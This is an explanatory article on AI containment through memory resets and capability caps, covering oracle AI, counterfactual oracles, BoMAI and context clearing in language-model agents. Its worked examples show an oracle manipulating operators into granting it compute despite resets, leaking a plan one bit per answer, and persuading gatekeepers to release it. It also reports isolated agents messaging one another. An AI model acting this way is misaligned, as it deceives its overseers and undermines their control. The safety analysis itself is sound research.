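# Resetting an AI between questions or capping its ability, and the problem of finding a safe level

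## What resetting and capping an AI mean, and who proposed them

Resetting and capping are two ways of containing an artificial intelligence whose abilities or motives its makers do not fully trust. Resetting an AI means returning it to a fixed starting state after an answer, a conversation or a task, so that nothing it picked up carries over. Capping an AI means deliberately setting an upper limit on its abilities. Writers on AI safety developed much of the early thinking about these methods for oracles, which are AIs that act on the world only by answering questions.

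Resetting and capping are often proposed together. A plain example is a reader's comment on an online post from March 2020. The post argued that even an oracle that could answer only "yes" or "no" could be dangerous, because it could answer correctly for long enough to earn its operators' trust and then spell out, one bit per answer, a procedure that served its own goal. The reader suggested that the operators plan all their questions in advance, so that no answer influenced the next question, and use several oracles that did not know of one another. Once the AI had reached some level of competence, they could also reset it after each answer, which would freeze that competence at a useful but not nefarious level, "assuming we can figure out where that line is".

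Most of the difficulty is in that last clause.

### Where the reset came from

In 1986, Eric Drexler, better known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested confining a machine and studying its output. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for such a machine. Part of the attraction is that people with opposed values can agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, without having to settle whose values to build into it.

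But confinement alone looked weak, because a confined oracle still talks to people. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, recounts a role-playing experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI. He persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts, although each gatekeeper would have received ten dollars for refusing. A superintelligent oracle would presumably do better. Researchers therefore looked for precautions to add to confinement, and resetting the AI is one of them.

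Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested the reset. He does not seem to have published the idea himself, so its exact date is uncertain. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) sets it out at length and names Ord in the acknowledgements. The journal *Minds and Machines* accepted that paper in May 2012 and published it in June. Armstrong's solo paper, written for a conference held in 2011, also advises readers to "reset the OAI [oracle AI] after each run". It is probably not an independent earlier source, because Armstrong refers the reader to the joint paper for the full treatment and also thanks Ord, without saying for what. The two papers were developed over the same period, and the reset most likely dates from about 2011.

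Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume an oracle that is well suited to resetting. It runs on one physical machine, its operators can restart it, and its background information sits in a separate store that it can read but not change. Using one machine means the operators have only one place to wipe, whereas a second copy running elsewhere would keep whatever the first had learned. The separate store lets them remove all trace of earlier questions from the oracle while keeping its background information, such as chemistry. Because the oracle cannot write to the store, it cannot leave notes there to read after a reset.

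Armstrong classes the reset as "epistemic" control, meaning a limit on what an oracle can learn or say, as opposed to a physical measure such as a sealed cage. He puts some weight on narrowing the output, perhaps to the three answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Among the other epistemic measures, he ranks the reset first, ahead of running the oracle inside nested virtual machines and restricting its input. His reason concerns the AI's motives, since a reset prevents certain kinds of long-term plan from forming. The reader of 2020 had a different reason, that a reset stops the AI from getting better, and a reset might well do one of these things but not the other.

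The idea of resetting an AI also comes from computer security. A 2012 news report on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, reposted in HotAir's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), mentions slowing down the AI's processor and regularly pressing the reset button as things to try if all else fails. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) want any container for testing a powerful AI to "support secure reset", so that researchers can restore the hardware to a pristine condition after each test. They aim to make tests safe and the results trustworthy, not to hold the AI at a chosen level of ability.

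### Stopping change and choosing a level

Resetting an AI stops it from changing between one question and the next, while capping it sets the level at which change stops. The 2020 comment proposes both in one sentence, so readers can easily and mistakenly assume that resetting an AI also caps it.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines an oracle as a black box that another program queries. An "agentic" oracle has a hidden state, which starts at a value *h*₀. Each exchange produces a response *r* and a new hidden state *h*′, so the same question can get a different response the second time.

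In these terms, a reset discards *h*′ after every response and restores *h*₀, so the oracle starts every question in the same state. A cap is a condition on *h*₀ itself. It requires that nothing the oracle can do from *h*₀ during one episode (the stretch of operation between two resets) exceeds a chosen limit. Resetting doesn't guarantee that this condition holds, because if the oracle is dangerous at *h*₀, each reset restores it to that same dangerous state.

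The reverse mistake is to cap a system that learns and then leave it running without resets. It may be below the limit at launch but above it a month later, so its operators must either reset it or keep measuring its ability.

How much a reset contributes to freezing competence depends on how much the AI would otherwise learn from use. Suppose, crudely, that competence is a single number, that it starts at *c*₀, and that each answered question adds an amount *g*. After *n* questions the competence is

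- *c*₀ + *ng* without resets,
- *c*₀ with a reset after every answer.

The larger *g* is, the more the reset matters. If *g* is zero, the two lines are the same and the reset adds nothing in this respect, although it may still break up long-term plans. This effect of *g* holds even though real competence is not one number and a system can also improve in the middle of a long episode, before any reset.

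The early literature took the possibility of a large *g* seriously. Armstrong repeats the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a capable AI could improve its own design, become more capable, and improve the design again. Someone could step in partway through that growth and halt it. The reader of 2020 evidently imagined this kind of AI, since the resets were to begin only once the AI was competent enough. Today's AI systems mostly gain their abilities in another way.

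### How the idea applies to language models

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers inside the function. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text, and later on example tasks, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the output scores better. After training, the developer ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged while the model is in use, so answering a question does not alter them.

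Any other information the model uses must be in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This text includes the developer's instructions, the user's question and the conversation so far. When the conversation ends, the model can no longer use that text unless other software has stored it.

Even a conversation that seems continuous to the user is a series of separate requests, each sent with a longer transcript. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless" and gives a knock-knock joke as an example. To get the next line of the joke, the programmer has to send the earlier lines again with the new one, because the model has kept nothing from the previous request.

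A model with fixed weights therefore begins every new conversation from the same *h*₀. Ordinary language models already have the reset that Ord suggested for a hypothetical oracle. It is a by-product of how they work, so developers didn't have to add it for safety.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Their design deliberately uses a fresh instance for each query, with no memory of earlier calls. They warn that feeding the system's outputs back into its next query would turn it into an agent, meaning a system that pursues a task over many steps, acting and then taking in the results of its actions.

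In practice, programmers also build agents by feeding outputs back to the model. They surround the model with a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The harness sends the model a task, and the model writes a command, such as one to search the web or edit a file. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the text in the context window and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done. The model itself retains no more between calls than it did before. According to Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, current agents keep almost no state between activations and rebuild each turn from a summary and stored notes. *ElephantAgent* (2026), which proposes a way to protect agents against tampering, treats the agent's tool set and memory files as state that lasts from one query to the next.

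Starting a new conversation does not fully reset an AI if information carries over from earlier ones, which can happen in several ways. A memory feature saves facts from one conversation and inserts them into the context window at the start of the next. Stored files do the same on a larger scale. An agent that writes a working program on Monday can run it on Tuesday, and it will do Tuesday's job better even though its weights have not changed. If the developer trains the model further on records of past conversations, some information from them enters the weights, and clearing the context window will not remove it. "State" therefore has to mean everything that can carry information from one query to another, including conversation text, stored notes, files and learned weights.

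This changes what the 2020 proposal would achieve. A plain language model's ability is already fixed between conversations, at whatever level it reached by the end of training. Resets keep it at that level but don't determine what the level is, so nearly all the protection against excessive ability has to come from the cap. Resets matter more for an agent that keeps files and notes, because what it stores can make the same weights more capable. A better harness can also make them more capable, and resets don't prevent the operator from installing one.

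### What anyone applying the idea has to settle

Anyone who resets an AI must decide what to erase, how often to erase it, and how much usefulness to give up. Armstrong and his co-authors were interested in how erasing affects the AI's incentives, particularly whether an AI that will remember nothing from before a reset still has a reason to plan beyond it.

A developer can cap an AI's ability by limiting its hardware, the knowledge that goes into the model, the effort it may spend on each question, or its access to tools and the outside world. These limits will not all restrain the same dangers.

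The "line" is really two levels of ability. The useful level is the lowest at which a system can do its intended job. The danger line is the lowest at which it could cause a stated catastrophe, given existing defences. A cap can make a system both useful and safe only if the useful level is below the danger line, and it may not be. Bostrom, who calls limiting an AI's ability in this way "stunting", saw a dilemma between an AI with too few limits to be safe and one with too many to be useful.

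Even if there is room between the two, the developer still has to find out which side of the danger line a particular system is on. This takes elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. A test that draws out less than the full ability will make the system look safer than it is. The system's ability also has to stay below the line after release, when users attach new tools to the model and somebody may train it further.

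## Carrying out a reset: what to erase, how often, and what it costs

To reset an AI completely, an operator has to find and erase all of its state. For the oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom imagined, that meant wiping a single machine. A current agent leaves traces in more places, and the operator controls only some of them.

### Where information survives

Conversation text is the easiest to erase, because the operator only has to leave the old transcript out of the next request. To check that the reset worked, the operator can log the exact text sent to the model and compare it with the text sent in a fresh session. Any extra text, apart from the new question, is state that the reset failed to erase.

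If the AI has a memory feature, deleting a chat may not delete the facts saved from it, such as the user's allergy to nuts, because they are kept in a separate store. The operator also has to empty that store or switch the feature off. The operator can check whether this worked in the same log, since any saved fact that reaches the model appears there.

Files and notes are harder to erase, because an agent with ordinary access to a computer can write almost anywhere on it. A search for leftover notes will miss information hidden in a file name, a changed setting or a comment inside a program. It is safer to delete the whole machine (usually a virtual one) and rebuild it from a saved image, which is similar to the secure reset that Babcock and colleagues want for test containers. The operator then needs to know only what a clean machine looks like. A checksum, which is a short number calculated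 from a file's contents, will confirm that the rebuilt disk matches the image. But if the agent spent Monday writing a program, the operator presumably wants to keep it, and anything copied to the new machine can carry notes with it.

Outside websites are even harder to reset. An agent with internet access can post a comment, upload a file or send an email, and the operator cannot restore someone else's server to an earlier state. Blocking connections beforehand is more reliable than cleaning up afterwards. Operators can check the block by logging all outgoing traffic, but the log covers only the routes they thought of. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reported that in July 2026 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages with one another.

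If the developer has trained the model on records of its use, erasing means restoring a copy of the weights saved before that training. The developer can use a checksum to confirm that it's the right copy. Restoring it also removes everything else the model gained from the training, and leaves other models trained on the same records unchanged.

Resetting an AI doesn't erase what people remember of its answers, so those answers can still shape their later questions. A chemist who learned something from Monday's answer will ask a better question on Tuesday. To prevent this, the operators could write all their questions in advance, as the reader suggested in 2020, and an auditor could later compare what they asked with the original list. But this also rules out follow-up questions, which are much of the reason to consult an expert.

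One test covers several of these places at once. The operator plants a random string of characters in one episode and searches for it in every later one. Finding the string shows that something has leaked, but not finding it is weaker evidence that nothing has, because information can survive in another form. Operators can also put the same questions to the AI before and after a reset and compare the answers, but they will need many repetitions. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that two models' scores varied between runs on identical questions even with the randomness setting at zero.

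### How much an answer can carry

Ord's version of the reset deliberately lets some information pass from one episode to the next. When the operators want to ask a follow-up question, they add the previous answer to the database that the oracle can read. Without that answer, a question such as "why does the second step fail?" would make no sense to the oracle. How much information can pass this way depends on how many different answers the oracle could have given.

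Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. If each answer is one of *M* possibilities, *N* answers can hold at most *N* × log₂ *M* bits.

- A thousand answers of "yes" or "no" hold at most 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text.
- A thousand answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined", the three that Armstrong suggested, hold at most about 1,585 bits.
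- One answer of 500 tokens holds up to about 8,300 bits, if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. (Tokens are the words and word fragments from which a language model builds its text, and log₂ 100,000 is about 16.6.)

So a single answer a few paragraphs long can carry about eight times as much information as a thousand yes/no answers. These figures are upper limits. Most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, so requiring an answer to be sensible English leaves far fewer choices, and requiring it to be correct as well leaves fewer still.

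Adding only the latest answer to the database keeps the amount below this ceiling at any one time, but old information can still persist. Each answer can repeat part of the one before it, so a message of a few hundred bits could pass through any number of follow-ups. The operators stop this only when they ask a question with no earlier answer attached.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim in the online post of March 2020 that a yes/no oracle could spell out a plan of its own. It could in principle, since any procedure can be written as a string of ones and zeros, but a plan of *n* bits takes *n* answers. Someone who asks one question a minute for eight hours a day gets 480 bits a day. At that rate, a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 50 days, though good compression might reduce that to about two weeks. A one-megabyte program would take more than 45 years. But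 a program that asks the questions automatically could finish in hours, so the slowness protects people only while a person asks the questions or the operators limit their number.

Counting bits also assumes that the oracle is free to choose each one. If the operators ask ordinary questions about chemistry and the oracle answers correctly, the chemistry determines the answers and leaves no room for a message. The oracle can send a message only through wrong answers, or through answers the operators can't check, and somebody would then have to read those answers as a code.

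One reader of the post made a similar objection, asking why anyone would ask "is the first bit 1?" and then go on to the second. Another pointed out that a malicious user would. Someone who wants a program for taking over the world can request it one bit at a time, and the yes/no format would only slow them down.

Resetting the oracle after each answer would not stop this user either. The user keeps the bits received so far and can include them in the next question, restoring the memory that the reset removed. The reset does help when the operators are honest and don't know that they are receiving a message. The oracle then has no record of how much of the message it has already sent, unless the next question happens to reveal it.

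An answer's length is a poor measure of its danger. A false "yes" to "is this vaccine safe?" takes only one bit. Limiting an oracle to short answers makes it hard to get a long blueprint out of it, but gives much less protection against a wrong answer that somebody acts on.

### Clearing conversations in practice

The best-known reset in a consumer product was a response to odd and even disturbing replies, not to secret plans. Users reported the replies in February 2023, soon after Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, as Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* recounts. Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply.

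Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that it set the limits because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. At the end of each session, the user had to clear the context by clicking a broom icon. Microsoft expected to lose little from the limits, because the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. It soon loosened the limits anyway, to six turns per session and 60 per day by 21 February, according to Comeau (2023) in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*.

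The broom button cleared only the conversation text. Because the chatbot was part of a search engine, it could in principle still find anything users published about their chats.

Developers have since put much of their effort into helping AIs carry information past the point where the context fills up. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are tools in which a language model writes and edits software, often over many steps. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that such tools remove old tool results and reasoning from the context or move them elsewhere. The tools also summarise early parts of a conversation when the window is nearly full, and users can clear or compress the history by hand. A growing set of memory tools saves whatever would be hardest to reconstruct, such as bug fixes and project-wide rules, in files the agent can read later.

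The notes an agent writes for itself let it continue its work after its context is cleared, but they are also state that a reset done for safety is meant to erase. A chatbot's memory feature raises the same conflict on a smaller scale, since the saved facts are useful because they outlast the conversation.

A compromise is to allow notes but limit their length. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) includes a test of a memory file that holds at most 1,500 words of general lessons from earlier problems. That is perhaps 2,000 tokens, so the file can hold at most around 33,000 bits, four times as much as the 500-token answer. The researchers could not distinguish the file's benefit from ordinary variation between runs. At least in that test, an operator would have lost little by deleting it.

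### What clearing does to the quality of answers

A reset can improve answers as well as harm them. Laban and Hayashi took 600 instructions from existing tests of six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school arithmetic, and split each one into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the remaining facts in later messages. Fifteen models attempted each problem ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

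Scores fell by 39% on average when the facts arrived piecemeal. When the models received the same pieces together in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the problems had lowered scores only slightly. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same problem grew by 112%. Models tended to guess at missing facts and propose a full solution too early, then rely on that solution even after new facts had come in.

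Two of the follow-up experiments come close to testing a reset. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, on four of the tasks, restating all the facts at the end of the piecemeal conversation raised the average score from 59.1 to 76.6. Giving the same facts in a new conversation produced an average of 90.9. In both cases the model had every fact in a single message, so the 14-point difference probably comes from leaving its earlier attempts in the context window. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the difference was 18 points. These models are old, and later ones may be less affected.

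Researchers disagree about why models get lost in multi-turn conversations. Laban and Hayashi blamed unreliable models, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Starting a new conversation with a complete request should help under either explanation. If Liu and colleagues are right, though, the result depends heavily on who writes that request and how well.

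Laban and Hayashi's set-up also favors a reset about as much as any could, because the simulated user's messages contain everything the model needs and erasing the model's own replies loses nothing of value. Real conversations are more mixed. Huang and colleagues had four models answer later user messages from a large set of real conversations, with different amounts of history, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. About 36% of the users' messages made sense with no history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full replies, or better, with about an eighth of the text. Deleting the whole history made the answers substantially worse.

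In one of their examples, a user asked for code that used a data-analysis method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With the earlier reply still in the context, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new code and introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code.

Condensing the history may be a compromise with few drawbacks in ordinary chat. *MT-OSC* (2026) describes a method that condensed the history and cut the number of tokens, with no statistically significant change in performance.

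*Agentic Context Management* provides the strongest evidence that the choice depends on the task. In its method, a second model describes what the user wants, based only on the user's messages, and then checks the earlier work against that description. The software replaces the conversation with the description and the work that passed the check. On programming problems in Laban and Hayashi's format, chosen for their difficulty, this raised the success rate from 15.8% to 64.4%. In tests with three other models, the rebuilt conversation beat the full history in 33 of 36 comparisons.

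The researchers then tried tau2-bench, a set of tasks that require an agent to use tools. When they deleted the agent's side of the conversation, every model scored 0%, because the results of its tool calls existed nowhere else. Rebuilding the conversation avoided this failure, but no version of the method beat keeping the full history. A cautious version scored 7 to 12 percentage points lower, though the difference was not statistically significant with only three runs per figure.

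In the same experiments, the notes were easily spoiled. When the second model could also read the earlier replies while working out what the user wanted, results on two of three kinds of task were worse than with no intervention. Telling it to rely only on the user's own requirements was not enough to fix this, but keeping the replies out of its input altogether worked. Rebuilding also lost most of the correct facts that the researchers had planted in the conversation. An operator who lets an agent write its own handover notes should therefore expect them to carry over some mistakes and leave out some facts.

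When an agent works through a long series of steps, the record of its own errors can make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. The task never required information from older turns, and the method suits only tasks of that kind. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for agents caught in a loop of errors. Whenever the history reaches a set length, the software hides all but the latest few rounds, and in one variant it adds a summary. A short history makes it easier for the agent to try a new approach, but the agent loses whatever it had learned from the old one.

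### How often to reset during a long task

Operators can reset an oracle after every answer and lose almost nothing if each question stands on its own, but Huang and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of the messages in real chats don't stand on their own. Resets are harder still on long tasks, because an agent that is reset partway through has to pick up the interrupted work again.

Ord has supplied a simple way of estimating this cost, years after he suggested resets for oracles. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks and recorded how long each task took a skilled human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. On this model an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. If *h* is the time horizon, here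 the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a four-hour horizon therefore completes an eight-hour task 25% of the time. (Only the ratio matters, so the same goes for a 16-hour horizon and a 32-hour task.)

Now suppose the operator divides the eight hours into eight one-hour runs and resets the agent after each. Each run succeeds 84.1% of the time, so all eight succeed 0.841⁸ or 25% of the time, the same as when the task isn't divided.

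Checking the work raises the success rate considerably. Suppose the operator can tell with certainty whether each run succeeded, and allows one fresh attempt if it did not. Both attempts then fail with probability 0.159², or about 2.5%, and the whole task succeeds about 81% of the time.

But each new run also depends on notes from the one before. If each of the seven handovers has a 5% chance of losing something essential, the task's chance of success falls to 0.81 × 0.95⁷, or about 57%. With the same losses and no checks, it would be only about 17%. The 5% is invented, and a small change in it matters because it applies seven times.

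The table below keeps the perfect check and the single retry, and varies the number of runs.

| Number of runs | Length of each | Success with no handover loss | Success with 5% loss per handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 81% | 57% |
| 16 | 30 minutes | 90% | 41% |

More frequent checks always help, but beyond four or five runs the handovers lose more than the checks gain. The improvement comes from the checking rather than the reset. An operator who checked the work every hour and let the agent keep its memory would get 81%, so on these assumptions the drop to 57% is due entirely to forgetting. Real checks are imperfect, and an error that they miss will go into the next run's notes as if it were correct.

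The constant failure rate is itself doubtful. It implies that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which presents METR's results, gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Ord had warned that his evidence was only suggestive and might not extend to other kinds of task, and in February 2026 he gave the assumption up. A new analysis of METR's data had convinced him, as he explains in Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. The formula becomes

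*P*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* = 1 gives the constant rate, a smaller *k* means that the rate falls during the task, and a larger *k* means that it rises. Ord put *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents.

This matters for resets because a new run may start again at the beginning of the curve. If the rate falls over time, the beginning is the most dangerous part. An agent that has got through it has perhaps worked out what the task requires, and a reset erases that knowledge. If the rate rises, perhaps because errors build up in the context, a fresh start is valuable. The next table applies the formula to the same eight-hour task and four-hour horizon.

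| Failure rate during a task | One run, no check | Eight runs, no checks or handover loss | One run, checked, one retry | Eight runs, checked, one retry each, 5% loss per handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = 0.6) | 35% | 9% | 58% | 40% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 25% | 25% | 44% | 57% |
| Rising (*k* = 2) | 6% | 71% | 12% | 69% |

If the rate is falling, hourly resets do worse than leaving the agent alone and retrying after a failure, but if it is rising, they do far better, even without checks.

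We can't tell from METR's curves which row is right. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such a curve can appear to have a falling failure rate even when the rate within every task is constant. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. The long tasks that agents still complete will mostly be the easier ones, which flattens the overall curve. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

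Zhao gets round the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If an agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others of the same length, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty, and that could explain the flattening without any fall in the failure rate. In METR's data, the repeated runs gave no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times, although the middle estimate for the strongest models was close to the *k* = 2 of the table.

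This is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify. One is that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. A long task might instead be harder from the start, in which case dividing it into hours would help less than the bottom row suggests. To test this, researchers would need runs of the same task at several lengths, and METR's data do not include any. Until then, an operator choosing a reset interval can at least run a sample of its own tasks several times each, with and without resets.

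## What a reset changes in the AI's incentives

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that a reset would block an oracle's long-term plans if the oracle valued its own continuous thread of existence, because nothing after the reset would belong to that thread. They added that a reset would be useless if the oracle valued any similar AI. The oracle that starts up after a reset is about as similar as an AI can be.

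They also claimed that a reset would stop an oracle from using its later answers to improve an earlier one. Suppose the operators ask whether a bridge design will survive a century of storms, and the oracle has only enough computing power for a rough answer. If they next ask which computer to buy, it could recommend the one that would help it finish the bridge calculation. If it were reset between the two questions, it would not remember the calculation and would have no reason to choose a computer for that purpose.

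The claim about later answers holds up fairly well, as long as the operators have erased everything that mentions the bridge. The claim about long-term plans depends on the oracle's values, which a reset may not change.

### A hundred questions

Suppose an oracle will receive 100 questions and gets each one right 60% of the time. It could also waste its first answer on persuading the operators to buy it more computing power, after which it would be right 90% of the time. The expected number of correct answers is

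- 100 × 0.6 = 60 if it simply answers,
- 0 + 99 × 0.9 = 89.1 if it wastes the first answer.

If the oracle's goal is to be right as often as possible over the whole series, manipulation is the better policy once there are four or more questions. With three questions, the two policies tie at 1.8.

A myopic objective counts only results within the present episode, which here is one question. Under this objective, wasting the answer scores 0 and answering scores 0.6, so the oracle answers.

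Now suppose the operators erase the oracle's memory after every answer but leave its goal unchanged. The new computers remain, and the oracle can use them on the second question without remembering how they got there. The manipulator therefore still gets 89.1, compared with 60 for an oracle that doesn't manipulate. Removing the new hardware at each reset would reduce the manipulator's total to 59.4, but the operators would first have to realise that they needed to reset the hardware too.

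Forgetting causes the manipulator some trouble if it can't tell how much computing power it has, because it then doesn't know whether it has already made its request. If it wastes every answer, it will score nothing. But it could waste each answer with a probability of about one in 17. It would then probably get the computers early on and lose about six answers altogether. Even with complete amnesia, it would average just under 80 correct answers, well above the honest score of 60.

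The same numbers apply to the claim about threads of existence. An oracle that cares only about answers from its own thread, and thinks the thread ends at the reset, gives the other 99 answers no weight, so the reset happens to make its objective myopic. An oracle that cares about correct answers from any similar oracle still compares 89.1 with 60. Operators who rely on the reset alone are therefore relying on the AI's view of personal identity, which they probably didn't choose and may not know.

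### Oracles that gain nothing from being read

A myopic objective is not enough if manipulation can increase the AI's reward before the episode ends. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle receives a question and chooses one output from *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. Each *o* ends the episode with some ordinary reward. The output *e* eventually leads somebody to release the oracle, which brings the highest possible reward, so any oracle that is good at maximising reward will choose *e*. They assume such an output exists because they want a design that is safe even with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, which should also be safe with a weaker one.

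The operators could switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. It would then have no reason to manipulate them, but no reason to be helpful either. The "counterfactual oracle" avoids this by occasionally hiding an answer for good. With a small probability there is an "erasure": no human sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing, the operators shut it down, and only then do they read what it said. The reward is

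*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity the operators asked about, *o* is the answer, *S* is a score for accuracy, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable score is −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when the oracle states the expected value of *F*.

Suppose the oracle's output is erased unread 1% of the time, and the oracle is rewarded only in those cases, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer then has an expected reward of 0.01. The output *e* has an expected reward of 0, because it is a wrong answer. The oracle therefore gives the correct answer, even though *e* would have freed it the 99% of the time that somebody read the output.

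The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could see a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones.

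An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have a worse fault. It would predict 10.5 for the same company, and publishing that prediction would make it come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The design also limits what the operators can ask. An automatic system has to be able to mark the answer, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The operators also can't put the same question to a second oracle when they lose the first answer, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

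A reader of *Oracle paper*, the online post announcing the work, suggested that the oracle could assume all its future answers would go unread too. The reply was that such a run of erasures is extremely unlikely and would probably leave the questioner very frustrated. The oracle would then base all its answers on that strange world, the reply said. At an erasure rate of 1%, the chance of even three erasures in a row is one in a million.

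Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can choose only from a list of answers that the operators believe to be safe, perhaps just "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. For example, the oracle might pick a company from a list and be rewarded according to how well the company's shares perform over the following week. The objective must still be limited to one question, or the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

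Splitting the work between oracles does not remove this danger. Suppose any five-bit message is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. The operators could ask two oracles for five bits each. If they can mark the first half and reward the first oracle before they start the second, neither gains from helping the other. If they can mark only the complete answer, each oracle may do best by supplying half of a message that gets them released. A single oracle that the operators reset between the halves has much the same incentives.

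### A boxed agent that keeps its memory

An AI can also have a myopic objective without having its memory wiped. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which learns from its whole history but tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. BoMAI's messages can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then the rewards for the episode are final. So gaining power outside the room would not increase its reward for that episode.

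BoMAI starts with a vast collection of possible models of the world, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues assume that the collection contains the true model of the world and that the mentor's actual way of choosing is among those BoMAI considers. They prove that the chance of the mentor taking over falls towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

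BoMAI's safety depends on it believing that outside events cannot change its rewards, and experience alone may not teach it this. It could model its reward as the number the operator types or as the number the computer finally holds in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later altered the stored number.

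Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each model's initial probability includes a factor of β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses within an episode and β is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells divide this probability by 1,024 when β = 0.5 and by ten billion when β = 0.1.

The penalty is useful only if dangerous models need the extra memory. Cohen and colleagues assume that they do, since such a model has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room while the episode is running. More exactly, they call a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. They assume that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. The safety theorem is then

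lim(β→0) *P*(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable model is always benign) = 1.

The operators can make it as likely as they wish that BoMAI eventually stops having outside ambitions, by making the memory penalty severe enough. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and BoMAI might act on a dangerous model in the meantime. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

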